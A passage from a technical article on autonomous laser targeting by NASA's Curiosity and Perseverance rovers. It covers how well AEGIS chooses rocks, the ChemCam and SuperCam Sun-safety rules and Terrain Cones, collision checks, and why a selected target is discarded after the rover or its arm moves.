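Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) caution in *AI for Science in Space* that the 93% figure measures whether ChemCam received the material scientists had requested, not whether AEGIS is good at finding things worth discovering. They add that a fair comparison with human targeting would have to give people the same images and the same time to decide as AEGIS.

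Blind aiming is a reasonable comparison for the choice the mission faced. After a drive, the team could have the rover fire at a fixed angle, run AEGIS or leave the laser off. A geologist could not pick the target because the pictures had not reached Earth. AEGIS is easily the best of those three options.

That doesn't show how AEGIS would compare with a geologist using the same NavCam picture. A geologist would probably be at least as good at hitting bedrock. AEGIS sometimes includes a rock's shadow when it outlines the rock, which a person would rarely do, and the error could pull the aim off the rock. The engineers planned to include a second detector if memory allowed, TextureCam, which learns from labelled pictures to distinguish types of surface, but Francis and Estlin's 2018 account mentions only Rockster.

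A geologist would also care which piece of bedrock the laser hit. One slab might show a change in layering, while the slab beside it looks like what the rover measured the week before. Hitting either one counts as a success in the 93% figure. The Curiosity figures don't come from a proper test of these choices. Such a test would give geologists the greyscale stereo picture and a few minutes to choose targets, with the same limits on range and size, and other scientists would then rate the choices without knowing who or what had made them.

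Wagstaff and colleagues ran a test closer to it, although they were studying novelty. Francis reviewed the candidates Rockster had outlined on Mars and marked 108 that the science team might have considered new or interesting. The researchers then took 28 sols with at least one such candidate and used each method to pick two targets per sol, for a maximum possible score of 54.

| Method | Novel targets among its choices |
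| --- | --- |
| Random choice | 14.5 on average |
| AEGIS with the scientists' settings | 23 |
| Best novelty detector, an isolation forest | 34 |

AEGIS beat chance but missed more than half of what it could have found. On sol 1683, for example, two of the eleven candidates showed plates of eroded layers, and AEGIS chose neither. Nobody had designed AEGIS to look for novelty, so this was hardly a malfunction. The test shows that a rock can match the scientists' request without being the one a scientist would have found most interesting. One weakness of the test is that a single person supplied the labels. Another is that he could label only what Rockster had outlined, so an odd feature that Rockster missed did not count against any method.

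AEGIS has nevertheless led to discoveries. On sol 1612 it selected the target with the highest chlorine concentration that ChemCam had ever measured, and on sol 1662 it selected one with unusual amounts of phosphorus, manganese and iron. The science team followed up both. But AEGIS had only a greyscale picture and no information about chlorine. Most likely, ChemCam measured more bedrock in more places, and some of it happened to be unusual. The scientists recognized the importance of the results afterwards. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly states that AEGIS applies preferences that scientists have defined but does not explain the geology.

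### The scientists' hesitation

Some of Curiosity's scientists were wary when AEGIS arrived. In Government Executive's *The Mars Robot Making Decisions on Its Own*, Francis said they felt a computer shouldn't make these decisions in place of human judgment, because the mission exists to give scientists a view of Mars. He replied that AEGIS runs "during periods when humans can't do this job at all". He compared it to cruise control, which holds a car's speed while the driver chooses where to go.

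The point about timing is strong. The comparison with cruise control fits pointing refinement well, because a person has already chosen the target and the software only holds the aim. It is weaker for target selection, because choosing one rock over another is a scientific decision, even if a small one, and drivers don't usually leave the choice of route to cruise control.

AEGIS has often given the scientists more data to use when they choose their own targets. Francis and Estlin describe a site with three kinds of rock within reach. If AEGIS has already measured one of them when the team starts planning, the team can spend the next sol's limited time on the other two. By June 2017 the team was running AEGIS after almost every drive for which the rover had enough power.

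Francis's reply depends on when AEGIS runs. If the team already had pictures and time to study them, the alternative would be to let a geologist choose the target, and the comparison with blind aiming would no longer justify using AEGIS.

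## Curiosity: the rules that keep sunlight out of ChemCam

Curiosity's flight software applies its Sun rules to every movement of the mast, including movements towards targets that AEGIS has already screened.

ChemCam has no cover to keep the Sun out, and the other cameras on the mast, which face the same way, sometimes have to point straight at the Sun. Mastcam, the rover's pair of colour cameras, photographs it to measure how much light the atmosphere blocks, and NavCam photographs it so the rover can calculate its heading. Mobility Engineering's *Mars Science Laboratory ChemCam Sun Safety* (2017) sets out the resulting requirement that the Sun must be allowed to cross ChemCam's view while other cameras work, but must never enter it during ChemCam's own observations, even after a rover fault. Two sets of rules meet that requirement, and the telescope's focus determines which set applies.

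### Two ways to overheat a telescope

The telescope has a fixed main mirror 110 millimetres across and a smaller secondary mirror that moves to adjust the focus. The secondary mirror's position also determines where sunlight concentrates inside the instrument.

With the focus set to about 2 metres, sunlight doesn't converge on any optical part, but it still heats a spot on the baffle, a shield around the secondary mirror. According to Peret and colleagues, a hot spot that stays in one place for more than a few minutes puts both the baffle and the mirror at risk. The mission calls this focus range "Sun-safe", although it is safe only for short exposures.

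Every other focus position is "Sun-unsafe". Depending on the exact position, sunlight may converge on the optical fibre or the camera's light sensor and can do serious damage within seconds.

Sunlight can harm ChemCam only if the telescope points too near the Sun while its focus is unsafe, so the flight software checks both pointing and focus commands. It blocks commands that would turn the mast towards the Sun while the focus is unsafe, or move the focus out of the safe range while the telescope points too near the Sun. It also requires ChemCam to be in Sun-safe focus when the mast moves for one of the other cameras.

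### How the engineers sized the cones

The rules use imaginary cones around the telescope's line of sight. Each angle below is a half-angle, measured from the centre of the cone to its edge.

| Part of the cone | Sun-safe focus | Sun-unsafe focus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angle within which the instrument is sensitive to the Sun | 8° | 5° |
| Angular margin | 3° | 3° |
| Largest error in the rover's attitude | 5° | 5° |
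| **Basic cone** | **16°** | **13°** |
| Addition | 3.65° for 15 minutes of solar motion | 4° for recovery from a fault |
| **Cone with the addition** | **19.65°** | **17°** |

Attitude here means the rover's orientation: how far it tilts and which way it faces.

The safe focus has the wider cone, presumably because sunlight can reach the baffle from a wider angle than it can reach the fibre or the sensor. The Sun-unsafe rules are still stricter, because they allow no time at all inside the cone.

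### Sun-safe focus: three minutes of tracking

In Sun-safe focus, the mast can follow the Sun for up to three minutes, during which the flight software allows any mast movement. After that, the next movement must end more than 19.65° from the Sun. The telescope then needs 15 minutes to cool before the Sun can re-enter the 16° cone.

The extra 3.65° is how far the Sun appears to move during the 15-minute cooling time. It travels 360° around the sky in one sol, which lasts 24 hours, 39 minutes and 35 seconds, or about 1,480 minutes, so it moves 0.243° a minute. If the mast stops just outside the larger cone and the Sun then moves directly towards the telescope's line of sight, it reaches the edge of the 16° cone as the cooling time ends.

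The rules are looser while the mast stays still. The Sun may then drift all the way across the 16° cone, which takes more than two hours along the widest path. The hot spot moves across the baffle as the Sun drifts, whereas tracking the Sun holds it in one place. If a command moves the mast more than three minutes into the transit, the movement must again end outside the larger cone.

The telescope can also cool by pointing at the ground, and the engineers set the limit at 20° below level. The horizon is lower when seen from a height because the surface of Mars curves away. The engineers modelled it as 4° below level, taking the summit of Mount Sharp, the mountain in Gale crater, as the extreme case. A telescope pointing 20° below level has its whole 16° cone beneath that horizon, so the Sun cannot enter it at any hour.

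### Sun-unsafe focus: the next 24 hours count too

ChemCam does most of its work in Sun-unsafe focus, including all its long-distance pictures and any laser shot at a rock that isn't about 2 metres away. The Sun must stay out of the 13° cone for the next 24 hours, even if the observation takes only ten minutes.

The long period guards against a jammed mast. If the mast jammed with the telescope pointing at the sky, 50° from the Sun and directly in the Sun's path, the Sun would reach the edge of the 13° cone in about two and a half hours, probably long before the next uplink.

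The extra 4° allows for a longer breakdown. Peret and colleagues say it gives the team at least 16 sols to recover the mast before the Sun could enter the telescope's view. Mars's axis tilts by about 25°, so the Sun's daily path moves north and south with the seasons. It moves fastest around the equinoxes, by almost exactly a quarter of a degree per sol, and at that rate it takes about 16 sols to move 4°.

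The result is a forbidden band extending 17° on either side of the Sun's path. Around an equinox, it covers about 29% of the sky. A band based only on the instrument's 5° sensitivity would cover about 9%, so more than two-thirds of the forbidden area allows for errors and breakdowns.

Sun-unsafe focus has its own horizon limit of 17° below level, which is the 13° cone plus the 4° drop of the horizon. The recovery margin, also 4°, is not included because the ground blocks the Sun on every sol.

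ChemCam sits about 2 metres above the ground, so on level terrain any rock within about 6.5 metres lies below the horizon limit. That is almost the laser's full range, so nearly all its targets on flat ground pass the check at any time of day. Targets uphill from the rover are more likely to need a check against the Sun's path.

### One pointing accepted, one refused

Suppose the team plans two ChemCam observations for noon, with the Sun almost overhead. The first is a laser measurement of a rock 4 metres away. The second is a picture of a distant ridge in the west, near where the Sun will set.

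| Check | Rock 4 metres away | Distant ridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Focus range | Sun-unsafe | Sun-unsafe |
| Good estimate of the rover's attitude? | Yes | Yes |
| Direction of the telescope | 27° below level | 5° above level |
| Below the 17° horizon limit? | Yes | No |
| Closest approach of the Sun in the next 24 hours | Irrelevant, because the ground blocks it | 15° |
| Result | **Accepted** | **Refused**, because 15° is less than 17° |

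The refusal guards against the mast jamming while it points at the ridge, even though the Sun is about 85° from the ridge at noon and the picture would take only minutes. If the mast jammed, the Sun would pass 2° outside the 13° cone that evening. But if the Sun's path were moving towards the ridge by a quarter of a degree per sol, it would reach the cone in eight sols, half the time that the engineers wanted for a recovery.

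Mastcam could photograph the same ridge at noon, because ChemCam would be in Sun-safe focus. The scientists would get a less detailed picture.

Curiosity's plan for sol 3728 contained observations of both types, and both passed. The laser target was below the horizon limit, while the long-distance picture was above it but just outside the forbidden band.

The mast's movement between two safe observations can be unsafe. The flight software won't let the mast cross the forbidden band above the horizon limit while ChemCam is in Sun-unsafe focus, so engineers have to command the focus back to the safe range first. They also have to allow for a hard stop that keeps the mast from turning past a certain point. Because of this stop, the mast may need to take the long way round to its next target, and that route can cross the band even if the direct one would not.

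### What the rules cost the scientists

In the first months of the mission, the team found these checks slow and easy to get wrong. It now approves some activities once, as templates with set limits on the Sun's position and the length of the observation. These activities include sunset films and pictures of Mars's moons crossing the Sun. Planners then only have to confirm each time that the limits hold. The planning software also produces more of the Sun-safety report automatically. Peret and colleagues say these changes were part of a wider effort that shortened the operations timeline by about half over the years.

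Better planning saves time but doesn't shrink the forbidden band. In *Sols 4134-4135*, a Curiosity planning update, Moore (2024) calls the band the "sun blob" and gives its width as 13° around the Sun's daily path, apparently leaving out the recovery margin. In March 2024 most of the distant features that the team wanted to photograph with ChemCam lay inside it. The blob was moving slowly south, as was the rover. But one outcrop on the ridge the team was studying, Fascination Turret, lay outside the blob, and the team planned pictures of it on both sols.

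### The rover has to know which way it is facing

All these angles depend on the rover's attitude, meaning how its body is tilted and which way it faces. The mast's joints give the telescope's direction relative to the body, and the flight software needs the attitude to convert that into a direction in the sky.

If the stored heading is wrong by 10°, a telescope that appears to be 17° from the Sun's path could be only 7° from it. The cone allows for an attitude error of 5°, so a 10° error would use up that allowance and most of the other margins. The flight software therefore does not move the mast, in either focus range, unless it has a good estimate of the attitude.

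Sumner explains in *Sols 2649-2652* that in January 2020, partway through a set of activities, some of Curiosity's information about its attitude turned out to be slightly wrong, and the rover stopped moving. It kept sending data, so the engineers could see what had happened, and they wrote a plan to give the rover the correct attitude information. Guzewich reports in *Sols 2653-2655* that the plan worked and that the team reused much of the science planned for the lost sols.

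Curiosity lost track of its orientation again in September 2023. Battalio (2023) says in *Sols 3955-3956* that the rover could not safely drive or move its arm or mast, so it missed a planned drive and some imaging. The immediate effect in both cases was a delay of a few days.

Recovering the attitude can be awkward, because one way to find it is to look at the Sun. Opportunity and its twin, Spirit, used accelerometers and pictures of the Sun, and could search the sky for it with a camera, according to *Attitude and Position Estimation on the Mars Exploration Rovers* by Ali, Vanelli and colleagues. Accelerometers sense gravity, so they show how a rover is tilted but not its heading, which comes from the position of the Sun.

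On Curiosity, ChemCam's telescope turns with the camera that searches for the Sun, so the rover may have to search without knowing how close the telescope is pointing to the Sun. Mobility Engineering says that engineers had to develop a search that would be safe for ChemCam even when the Sun's location was unknown. Sun-safe focus presumably makes this possible, because it gives the rover minutes to work instead of seconds.

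The attitude estimate can also get worse while a rover is parked. Tech Briefs describes a case where errors in the measured heading looked like real movements of the rover. Operators avoided this by turning off tilt monitoring, which was reasonable on flat ground but risky on a slope, where a rover is more likely to slip. A software update then let them ignore apparent changes in heading while still monitoring tilt. The update stopped the attitude error from growing during long periods of arm work, so instruments on the mast pointed more accurately.

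### Terrain Cones: when a hill blocks the Sun

The flight software models the horizon as a smooth line 4° below level. It has no information about real hills, so it treats a cliff in front of the rover as open sky. If the Sun's path passes behind the cliff, the software blocks a picture of the rock face, even though no sunlight could reach the telescope from that direction.

The team can use Terrain Cones to override the flight software's Sun check. For each cone, the team sends the rover the coordinates of a point on the hill and the half-angle of the cone around that point. The software suspends the check inside the cone. The team can combine several cones to cover a larger area.

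Before sending one, planners use their planning software to check that the whole picture fits inside the cone and that a second cone, 13° wider, lies below the top of the hill. The wider cone keeps the margins of the basic Sun-unsafe cone. It doesn't need the extra 4° for recovery, presumably because the hill will still block the Sun if the mast jams for several weeks.

The 13° requirement rules out many hills. If the target is level with the rover and a kilometre away, the hill has to rise more than 230 metres above the target. The method works best on nearby cliffs, steep buttes and dunes. Peret and colleagues give an example from sol 2402, when a Terrain Cone allowed ChemCam to photograph a target that the ordinary rules would have forbidden.

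Such pictures are scientifically valuable. ChemCam's camera, the RMI, was originally meant to document the rocks that the laser had hit, but new software in 2015 let it focus automatically on distant terrain. *Observing the Yardang unit at Gale crater on Mars with ChemCam's RMI* (Le Mouélic, Gasnault and colleagues, 2025) describes its pictures of a large formation of pale rock, which researchers interpret as a series of fossil dunes and wind-eroded surfaces. One mosaic of 60 frames shows fine layers and erosion patterns that pictures from orbit could not resolve. Curiosity may never reach the formation, so pictures taken from a distance could be the best views of it that scientists get. It is unclear from the paper whether any of these pictures needed a Terrain Cone, so it is stronger evidence for long-distance imaging in general than for the cones.

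Terrain Cones are risky because they remove the last check. Normally, the mission loses only an observation if someone mistypes an angle. But if an engineer mistakenly places a Terrain Cone over open sky, the flight software accepts a pointing that could ruin the telescope. The cone also has to match where the rover is parked, because a nearby hill covers a different part of the sky after a drive.

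Several things limit that risk. People can see the hill in the rover's pictures, and judging whether rock blocks the Sun is much easier than calculating the Sun's path for the next 24 hours. The flight software still enforces the normal rules everywhere outside the cone. A misplaced cone would do harm only if the Sun crossed the exposed part of the sky while the telescope was pointing there at an unsafe focus.

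The tradeoff seems reasonable when a tall hill fills the wider cone with some margin. It is harder to justify when the summit rises barely above the cone, because a small error in locating the summit could expose the telescope to the Sun, and the scientists would gain only one more picture. Peret and colleagues warn that the team must use the feature with care.

### A telescope that needs fewer rules

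SuperCam's designers kept the same type of telescope for Perseverance but made it more tolerant of heat. They changed the secondary mirror's baffle to absorb 30% less heat and doubled the rate at which the mirror's support can conduct heat away.

SuperCam can therefore track the Sun for a full sol in Sun-safe focus, compared with three minutes for ChemCam. It has essentially no Sun restrictions in that focus range, so Perseverance's planners do not have to time solar pictures or wait for the telescope to cool.

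Sun-unsafe focus is still dangerous on Perseverance. Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2024) report in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* that the rover's flight software refuses unsafe pointings and focus movements. But engineers cut a total of about 7° from the angular margins, which opened up significant areas around the rover. The reduction came partly from the new design and partly from better knowledge of how accurately the rover measures its attitude and points its mast. The landing site also helped, because Jezero crater is flatter than Gale.

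## Perseverance: two layers of checks on every SuperCam target

Several conditions can keep Perseverance from measuring a rock, including sunlight, the position of the rover's own arm, and a poor estimate of the rock's distance.

SuperCam first fired at rocks that AEGIS had chosen on sol 442, 18 May 2022. There were two of them, and one lay about 5 metres from the rover, according to JPL's *Perseverance's SuperCam Uses AEGIS For the First Time* (2022). Its name, AEGIS_0442B, gives the sol and marks it as the second target of the day. The laser hit ten points in a line across it. To get that far, a rock has to pass through six steps:

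1. The rover takes a stereo pair of NavCam images in a direction that the team chose before the drive. AEGIS cannot select a rock outside the picture.
2. Rockster traces closed outlines in the picture. If shadow or dust blurs a rock's edge, Rockster may miss the rock.
3. AEGIS filters the candidates. It discards any that are too small for the raster, out of the laser's range or at a distance that the stereo pair can't measure well. It also discards a rock if SuperCam would have to point too near the Sun to measure it, or if the laser beam would hit the rover on the way.
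4. AEGIS ranks the remaining rocks, selects the best and places a target frame on each one, so that SuperCam can find it again. The early version chose one or two rocks, and an upgrade in February 2023 raised the maximum to five, according to NASA's *SuperCam Gains New Artificial Intelligence Capabilities with AEGIS Upgrade*.
5. Just before the observation, the rover checks whether it has driven or moved its arm since AEGIS chose the rock. If it has, it discards the target.
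6. The flight software checks the commands that turn the mast, focus the telescope and fire the laser, and refuses any that are unsafe.

### Distance, Sun and collisions

A wrong distance would hinder SuperCam's autofocus. It would also shift the aim, because SuperCam sits slightly to one side of the NavCams.

To avoid the Sun, JPL says, operators define "keep-in zones" where AEGIS may select targets, and AEGIS calculates the Sun's position at the time. The Sun was unlikely to matter for AEGIS_0442B. SuperCam's telescope is about 2 metres above the ground, so on level terrain it would have pointed about 22 degrees downwards to see a rock 5 metres away.

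The collision check is more complicated because the rover changes shape. Its body tilts when a wheel climbs a stone, and its arm moves at five joints. Francis and colleagues explain that AEGIS therefore uses the actual positions of the suspension and arm when it checks the beam's path. This check presumably became more important with the 2023 upgrade, which let AEGIS choose rocks in front of the rover, where the arm works, as well as on its right.

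*The SuperCam Instrument Suite on the NASA Mars 2020 Rover* (Wiens, Maurice and colleagues, 2020) gives the maximum energy of a laser pulse as 14 millijoules, about enough to lift a one-gram paper clip 1.4 metres on Earth. But the telescope concentrates that energy on a spot less than half a millimetre wide, and SuperCam typically fires about 300 pulses at each target.

The flight software keeps the beam off the rover and out of a margin around it. JPL puts Perseverance's pointing accuracy at about 1 milliradian (3 millimetres at 3 metres), so a beam that should pass 2 millimetres from the arm could hit it. The measured position of the arm will be slightly wrong too. The beam also narrows on its way to the rock, so it is wider where it passes the arm than where it hits the rock.

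### Why the rover checks twice

AEGIS can protect the rover only from AEGIS's own choices. On sol 374, Perseverance's drill had a minor fault, and the arm stayed in front of the rover, touching the rock it had been working on. The next morning, the plan continued with a laser shot that people had aimed at another part of the scene, but the arm was in the way.

The Rover Collision Model, a module of the flight software, blocked the shot. Vandi Verma, who designed the module, describes the incident in NASA's *How the Rover Averts Collisions and Zaps*. The module also predicts each arm movement and stops the arm before it can hit the rover's body. AEGIS had no part in choosing the rock, so its filters could not have stopped the shot.

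The rover was safe, but it lost the measurement. If AEGIS had been choosing a target that morning, it would have found the arm in front of that rock, rejected the rock and looked for another. The flight software cannot do that because it receives only the command, without a list of alternative targets.

The flight software's check is also useful for AEGIS's own targets, because engineers have changed AEGIS since it arrived and any change could introduce a bug.

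### What a clean record shows

The flight software has never had to intervene against AEGIS on Perseverance. Francis and colleagues reported this in September 2024, when AEGIS had selected 170 targets. JPL says the same on a page that gives the total as 293 targets as of 11 May 2026.

If each of the 293 targets independently has the same chance, p, of causing a refusal, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)²⁹³.

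| Chance of a refusal per target | Chance of no refusals in 293 targets |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 75% |
| 0.5% | 23% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.3% |

Statisticians usually use a cutoff of 5%, which gives an upper bound of about 1% per target. A shortcut gives almost the same answer. When no events occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n, which here is 3/293.

So the record rules out frequent refusals but not occasional ones. AEGIS selected 123 targets between the two counts, or about 76 a year. At that pace, a 1% refusal rate would mean roughly one refusal every sixteen months. The scientists would lose very little, since a refusal normally means one missed observation.

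The true bound is probably somewhat higher than 1%, because the targets aren't fully independent. Two rocks from the same run share a source image, an arm position and a time of day. If AEGIS had always chosen rocks in pairs, there would be only about 147 separate runs and the bound would be 2%. The count is also of targets that AEGIS selected, and the rover may not have measured all of them. Future targets may also differ, for example if the rover works on steeper ground or with its arm out more often.

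According to Francis and colleagues, AEGIS has never sent an unsafe command, so the flight software has had no unsafe AEGIS command to refuse. This record therefore provides little evidence of whether the flight software would stop an unsafe shot.

Other activities provide some evidence. The blocked shot on sol 375 was a success, and NASA reports that the Rover Collision Model had made more than 64,000 checks by sol 460 without an error. That is far more than the 293 targets, but most of the checks were presumably of safe movements, so they show that the model rarely stops the rover without cause. NASA does not report how many unsafe commands the model received, so we cannot tell how often it would miss a collision.

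### Could both checks fail together?

AEGIS uses the Rover Collision Model to filter its candidates, and the flight software uses the same model to decide whether the laser may fire, so the two collision checks aren't independent.

If engineers had left a cable clamp out of the model, AEGIS would accept a rock behind the clamp, the flight software would calculate the same clear path, and the laser would fire. The cable fittings on Opportunity's deck caused a similar mistake. A wrong reading from a joint in Perseverance's arm could have the same effect, because both checks rely on the arm's reported position. The margin around the rover would cover a small error but not a large one.

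This makes a big difference to how much protection two checks give. If each missed one unsafe target in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, both would miss about one in ten thousand. If they always missed the same ones, the second check would add nothing and the figure would stay at one in a hundred. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

The clean record doesn't rule out an error shared by both checks, because such an error would never cause a refusal. But people would probably have noticed if the laser had hit the rover. SuperCam should have returned the spectrum of metal or paint instead of rock, and the science team regularly discusses the results from AEGIS targets.

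Sharing the model is still a reasonable choice. AEGIS's filter is meant to predict which shots the flight software would block. With a different model, AEGIS would sometimes choose rocks that the flight software then blocked, and sometimes skip rocks that were safe to measure. Engineers would also have two models to test and maintain.

The flight software can still catch many mistakes. For example, AEGIS might check one rock and then, because of a bug, point SuperCam at another, or the arm might move between the selection and the shot. In both cases, the flight software would run the model again with the actual pointing and the latest arm position, and get a different result.

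The Sun checks may also share a weakness. Curiosity's Sun rules depend on the rover's estimate of its own attitude. If AEGIS and the flight software on Perseverance share such an estimate, which seems likely, an error in the heading would shift both checks by the same angle. Operators could reduce this risk by using the keep-in zones to limit AEGIS to ground close to the rover, because the telescope would then point well below the horizon and the heading would hardly matter.

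### When AEGIS finds nothing, or finds soil

The actual failures were much less serious. In a few runs, AEGIS selected no target because its filters had removed every candidate. It then placed no target frame, and SuperCam didn't attempt the measurement.

One of these runs followed an AutoNav drive, so the team couldn't know exactly how the rover would be oriented when it stopped. It stopped on a slope that tilted the camera upwards, and the west-facing source image included the Sun. Rockster found very few rocks in the glare, and AEGIS discarded all of them because the stereo pair gave unreliable distances.

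The rover was in no danger. The distance filter had worked correctly, since a laser shot based on those distances would probably have been out of focus or missed. But people had to fix the cause, so for the rest of that series of drives they chose directions for the source image that would usually avoid the west, even though AutoNav controlled how the rover arrived.

AEGIS also sometimes selects regolith, the loose soil and broken rock on the surface. This tends to happen where there are only a few small, dark or shadowed stones. Rockster may outline a pale patch of ground between them, which then outscores the stones because the usual settings favour pale targets. This seems to be more common on rough-looking ground, probably because it gives Rockster more edges to join into closed shapes.

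Nothing about such a shot would trigger the Sun check or the collision check. SuperCam gets a valid measurement of something the scientists didn't ask for, though they sometimes choose regolith themselves. Francis and colleagues say this happens in a small minority of cases but give no percentage, so there is no figure for Perseverance to compare with the 93% success rate from Curiosity's first year.

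### Half the measurements on a long drive

AEGIS has been most useful when Perseverance has had long distances to cover. Between sols 1092 and 1175, the rover drove 2.44 kilometres from Bunsen Peak to Bright Angel. Driving took up much of each plan, sometimes leaving little time to measure rocks that people had chosen before the rover set off.

The team used AEGIS in 45 of the 48 plans for those 83 sols. AEGIS chose 56 of the 112 targets that SuperCam measured with its laser and infrared spectrometer. It chose at least half of the targets in 35 plans and all of them in 12.

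On average, SuperCam measured a target every 22 metres along the route. Counting only the targets that people chose, the average was one every 44 metres. Most of the AEGIS measurements probably added to what the team would have collected, because they took place after drives, when people had no pictures to choose from. But AEGIS may not have quite doubled the amount of data, since without it the team might have found time and energy for a few more targets of its own.

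Francis and colleagues picked this campaign as an example of heavy driving, so the share of one half is probably above the mission average. Outside such campaigns, the team still includes AEGIS in most plans with a drive, unless energy is very short or another activity needs the time.

This takes operators little effort. They choose where the source image will point, confirm a few settings and make sure that nothing in the plan will move the rover or its arm between the selection and the measurement. They prepare the SuperCam commands as they would for a target they chose themselves.

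Early results can also affect where the rover goes next. NASA's *Perseverance Now Selects its Own Targets to Zap* points out that a measurement right after a drive can alert the team to an unusual rock before the rover leaves. Finding nothing unusual can be just as helpful. In one case JPL describes, SuperCam data from AEGIS targets showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the team was looking for, so the team moved on without taking the time to collect a sample.

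### A preference for pale rock

The usual target profile on Perseverance favours pale outcrop. Bedrock where the rover operates is generally lighter than the surrounding regolith, so brightness is a convenient way to tell them apart. The profile also works fairly well where there is little outcrop, and AEGIS then often selects a "float" rock, one lying loose on the surface. The team has found that one profile suits many kinds of terrain and has kept it for long periods.

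This affects the data as a whole, and matters more when AEGIS supplies a large share of it. For example, on a route where half of the rocks within range are pale, people might choose pale rocks half the time and AEGIS might choose them nine times out of ten. If each supplied half of the targets, 70% of the measured rocks would be pale. A scientist who treated the measurements as a representative sample would overestimate how common pale rock was.

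People don't sample evenly either, because they choose rocks that look interesting. AEGIS's preference is at least recorded in its settings, and its targets are labelled with its name, so researchers can analyse them separately. SuperCam measures the targets chosen by AEGIS and by people in the same way, so the results are directly comparable.

The preference has also led to a useful find. On sol 910, just after Perseverance had driven onto a carbonate-bearing deposit called the Margin Unit, AEGIS chose a shiny, pale float rock about 5 centimetres across. Beck, Dehouck and colleagues report in *SuperCam detections of hydrated-silica in the Jezero crater* that nine of the ten measured points averaged 75% silica by weight, while the tenth hit dust or a dark coating. Of the more than 500 targets SuperCam had measured by then, no other was like it.

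Silica interests the mission because on Earth it preserves some of the oldest known microfossils. *From hydrated silica to quartz* (Beck, Beyssac and colleagues, 2025) describes six silica-rich targets in Jezero, including the one from sol 910. AEGIS chose two of them, and people chose the other four. Of AEGIS's two, the sol 910 rock most closely resembles chalcedony, a very fine-grained form of silica, and the other is probably quartz.

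JPL says the sol 910 rock formed in an ancient hydrothermal system, where hot water moves through rock. Beck, Beyssac and colleagues prefer that explanation for all six targets, but they found the silica only in loose rocks and can't say where it came from. They used SuperCam's Raman spectrometer, which identifies minerals from scattered laser light, on only one of the six, a rock that people had chosen.

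AEGIS chose the sol 910 rock by its appearance, as it did the chlorine-rich target on Curiosity. The silica-rich targets in Jezero all happened to be pale or to contain pale material. AEGIS would probably have ranked a dark rock of equal interest below a paler one beside it. Nobody has published a count of the dark rocks that AEGIS has passed over. The team could estimate the number by running AEGIS with other profiles on source images already on Earth, much as Wagstaff and colleagues did for novel rocks with Curiosity's images.

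## Perseverance: why a selected target is discarded when the rover or arm moves

AEGIS clears a rock for SuperCam by checking the line from the telescope to the rock with the rover and arm in their current positions. If either moves before the laser fires, the result may no longer hold, so the rover discards the target, as Francis and colleagues explain.

### After a drive

Suppose AEGIS selects a rock 3 metres straight ahead, and the rover then moves half a metre to one side, ending up facing the same way. The rock's bearing has shifted by about 9.5° (the arctangent of 0.5 ÷ 3), or 165 milliradians, while the points in a raster are only 1 to 2 milliradians apart. *The Mars 2020 Engineering Cameras and Microphone on the Perseverance Rover* (Maki, Gruel and colleagues, 2020) gives the NavCams' resolution as 0.33 milliradians per pixel, so in a new picture the rock would appear about 500 pixels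 from where AEGIS found it.

The distance to the rock barely changes, from 3 metres to 3.04 metres. If SuperCam reused the old angles, it would probably still focus well and return a good spectrum, but of the ground half a metre from the rock.

In principle, the rover could calculate the target's new direction from its estimate of its own movement, but to aim within 1 milliradian at 3 metres, it would need to know its sideways movement to within 3 millimetres and its heading to within 0.06°. It would also have to repeat the safety checks, because after a turn part of the rover could be in the way, and on a slope the telescope might have to point closer to the Sun.

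People on Earth work under the same restriction. They choose SuperCam targets only from pictures the rover took after its latest drive, which the team calls post-drive imaging.

The mission loses very little by discarding targets after a drive. On the long traverse from Bunsen Peak to Bright Angel, Perseverance averaged about 50 metres per uplink plan, so after a typical drive the old target would have been beyond the laser's range.

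### After an arm movement

Arm movements are harder to judge, because many of them do not affect the laser. The beam starts about 2 metres above the ground, so if the rock lies 3 metres from the foot of the mast on level ground, the beam is about 1 metre high halfway there. A turret hanging at that height could block the beam, but the beam might pass safely over a turret lowered to the ground.

Moving the arm can also shift the laser's aim, even if the arm stays clear of the beam. Mars 2020's *Camera Instrument Data Products* (2022), the specification for the mission's image files, notes that the arm is heavy and strong enough to tilt the whole rover. A tilt of 0.1° towards or away from the rock would move the aim by 1.7 milliradians, or about 5 millimetres at 3 metres. That could make the laser miss a narrow vein, though it would hardly matter on a broad slab of bedrock.

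A target can also become unsafe because the arm fails to move, as happened after the drill fault on sol 374. Checking only for movement would not have caught this, so AEGIS still has to use the arm's actual position when it selects a rock.

### How the rover applies the rule

1. AEGIS selects a rock and places a target frame on it.
2. The SuperCam measurement follows, either immediately or later in the plan.
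3. When the measurement is due, the rover checks whether the arm or the mobility system (the wheels and suspension) has moved since AEGIS selected the rock.
4. If neither has moved, the mast points SuperCam using the target frame, and the flight software makes its own checks.
5. If either has moved, the rover refuses the target and the mission loses the observation.

Francis and colleagues don't explain how the rover detects the movement in step 3. But Perseverance already keeps a suitable record, the rover motion counter, which the Mars 2020 specification compares to a clock that ticks only when something moves.

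The counter is a set of ten numbers, plus two more for the X-ray instrument PIXL. Three of the ten are for the rover's location, and the other seven are for mechanisms: the main arm, a small arm that handles sample tubes inside the rover, the drill, the mast, the high-gain antenna, the carousel of drill bits and the station that seals the tubes. When a mechanism starts to move, its number goes up by one and becomes odd. When the mechanism stops, its number goes up by one again and becomes even.

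With made-up numbers, a check based on the counter would work like this:

| Event | Drive | Arm | Mast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AEGIS selects a rock | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| The rover sleeps and wakes | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| The arm starts to move | 24 | 7 | 10 |
| The arm stops | 24 | 8 | 10 |
| The SuperCam measurement is due | 24 | **8** | 10 |

The arm's number is now 8 instead of 6, so the rover refuses the target. It would refuse even if the arm had returned to the same position, because the numbers count movements, not positions. A check that compared joint angles would accept the target in that case.

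Such a check would also have to compare the drive number. Each drive normally resets the mechanism numbers to zero, so after a drive and three arm movements the arm's number would be 6 again. A check that compared only the arm's number would accept a target from the rover's previous location. The drive number also goes up when the wheels steer or dig without taking the rover anywhere, so the rover might discard a target after hardly moving.

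The check has to ignore the mast's number, since the mast must turn to aim SuperCam. Francis and colleagues name the arm and the mobility system only as examples, so movement of other mechanisms may count too. If moving the high-gain antenna counts, a routine radio session with Earth could cause the rover to discard a target.

### Targets that survive the night

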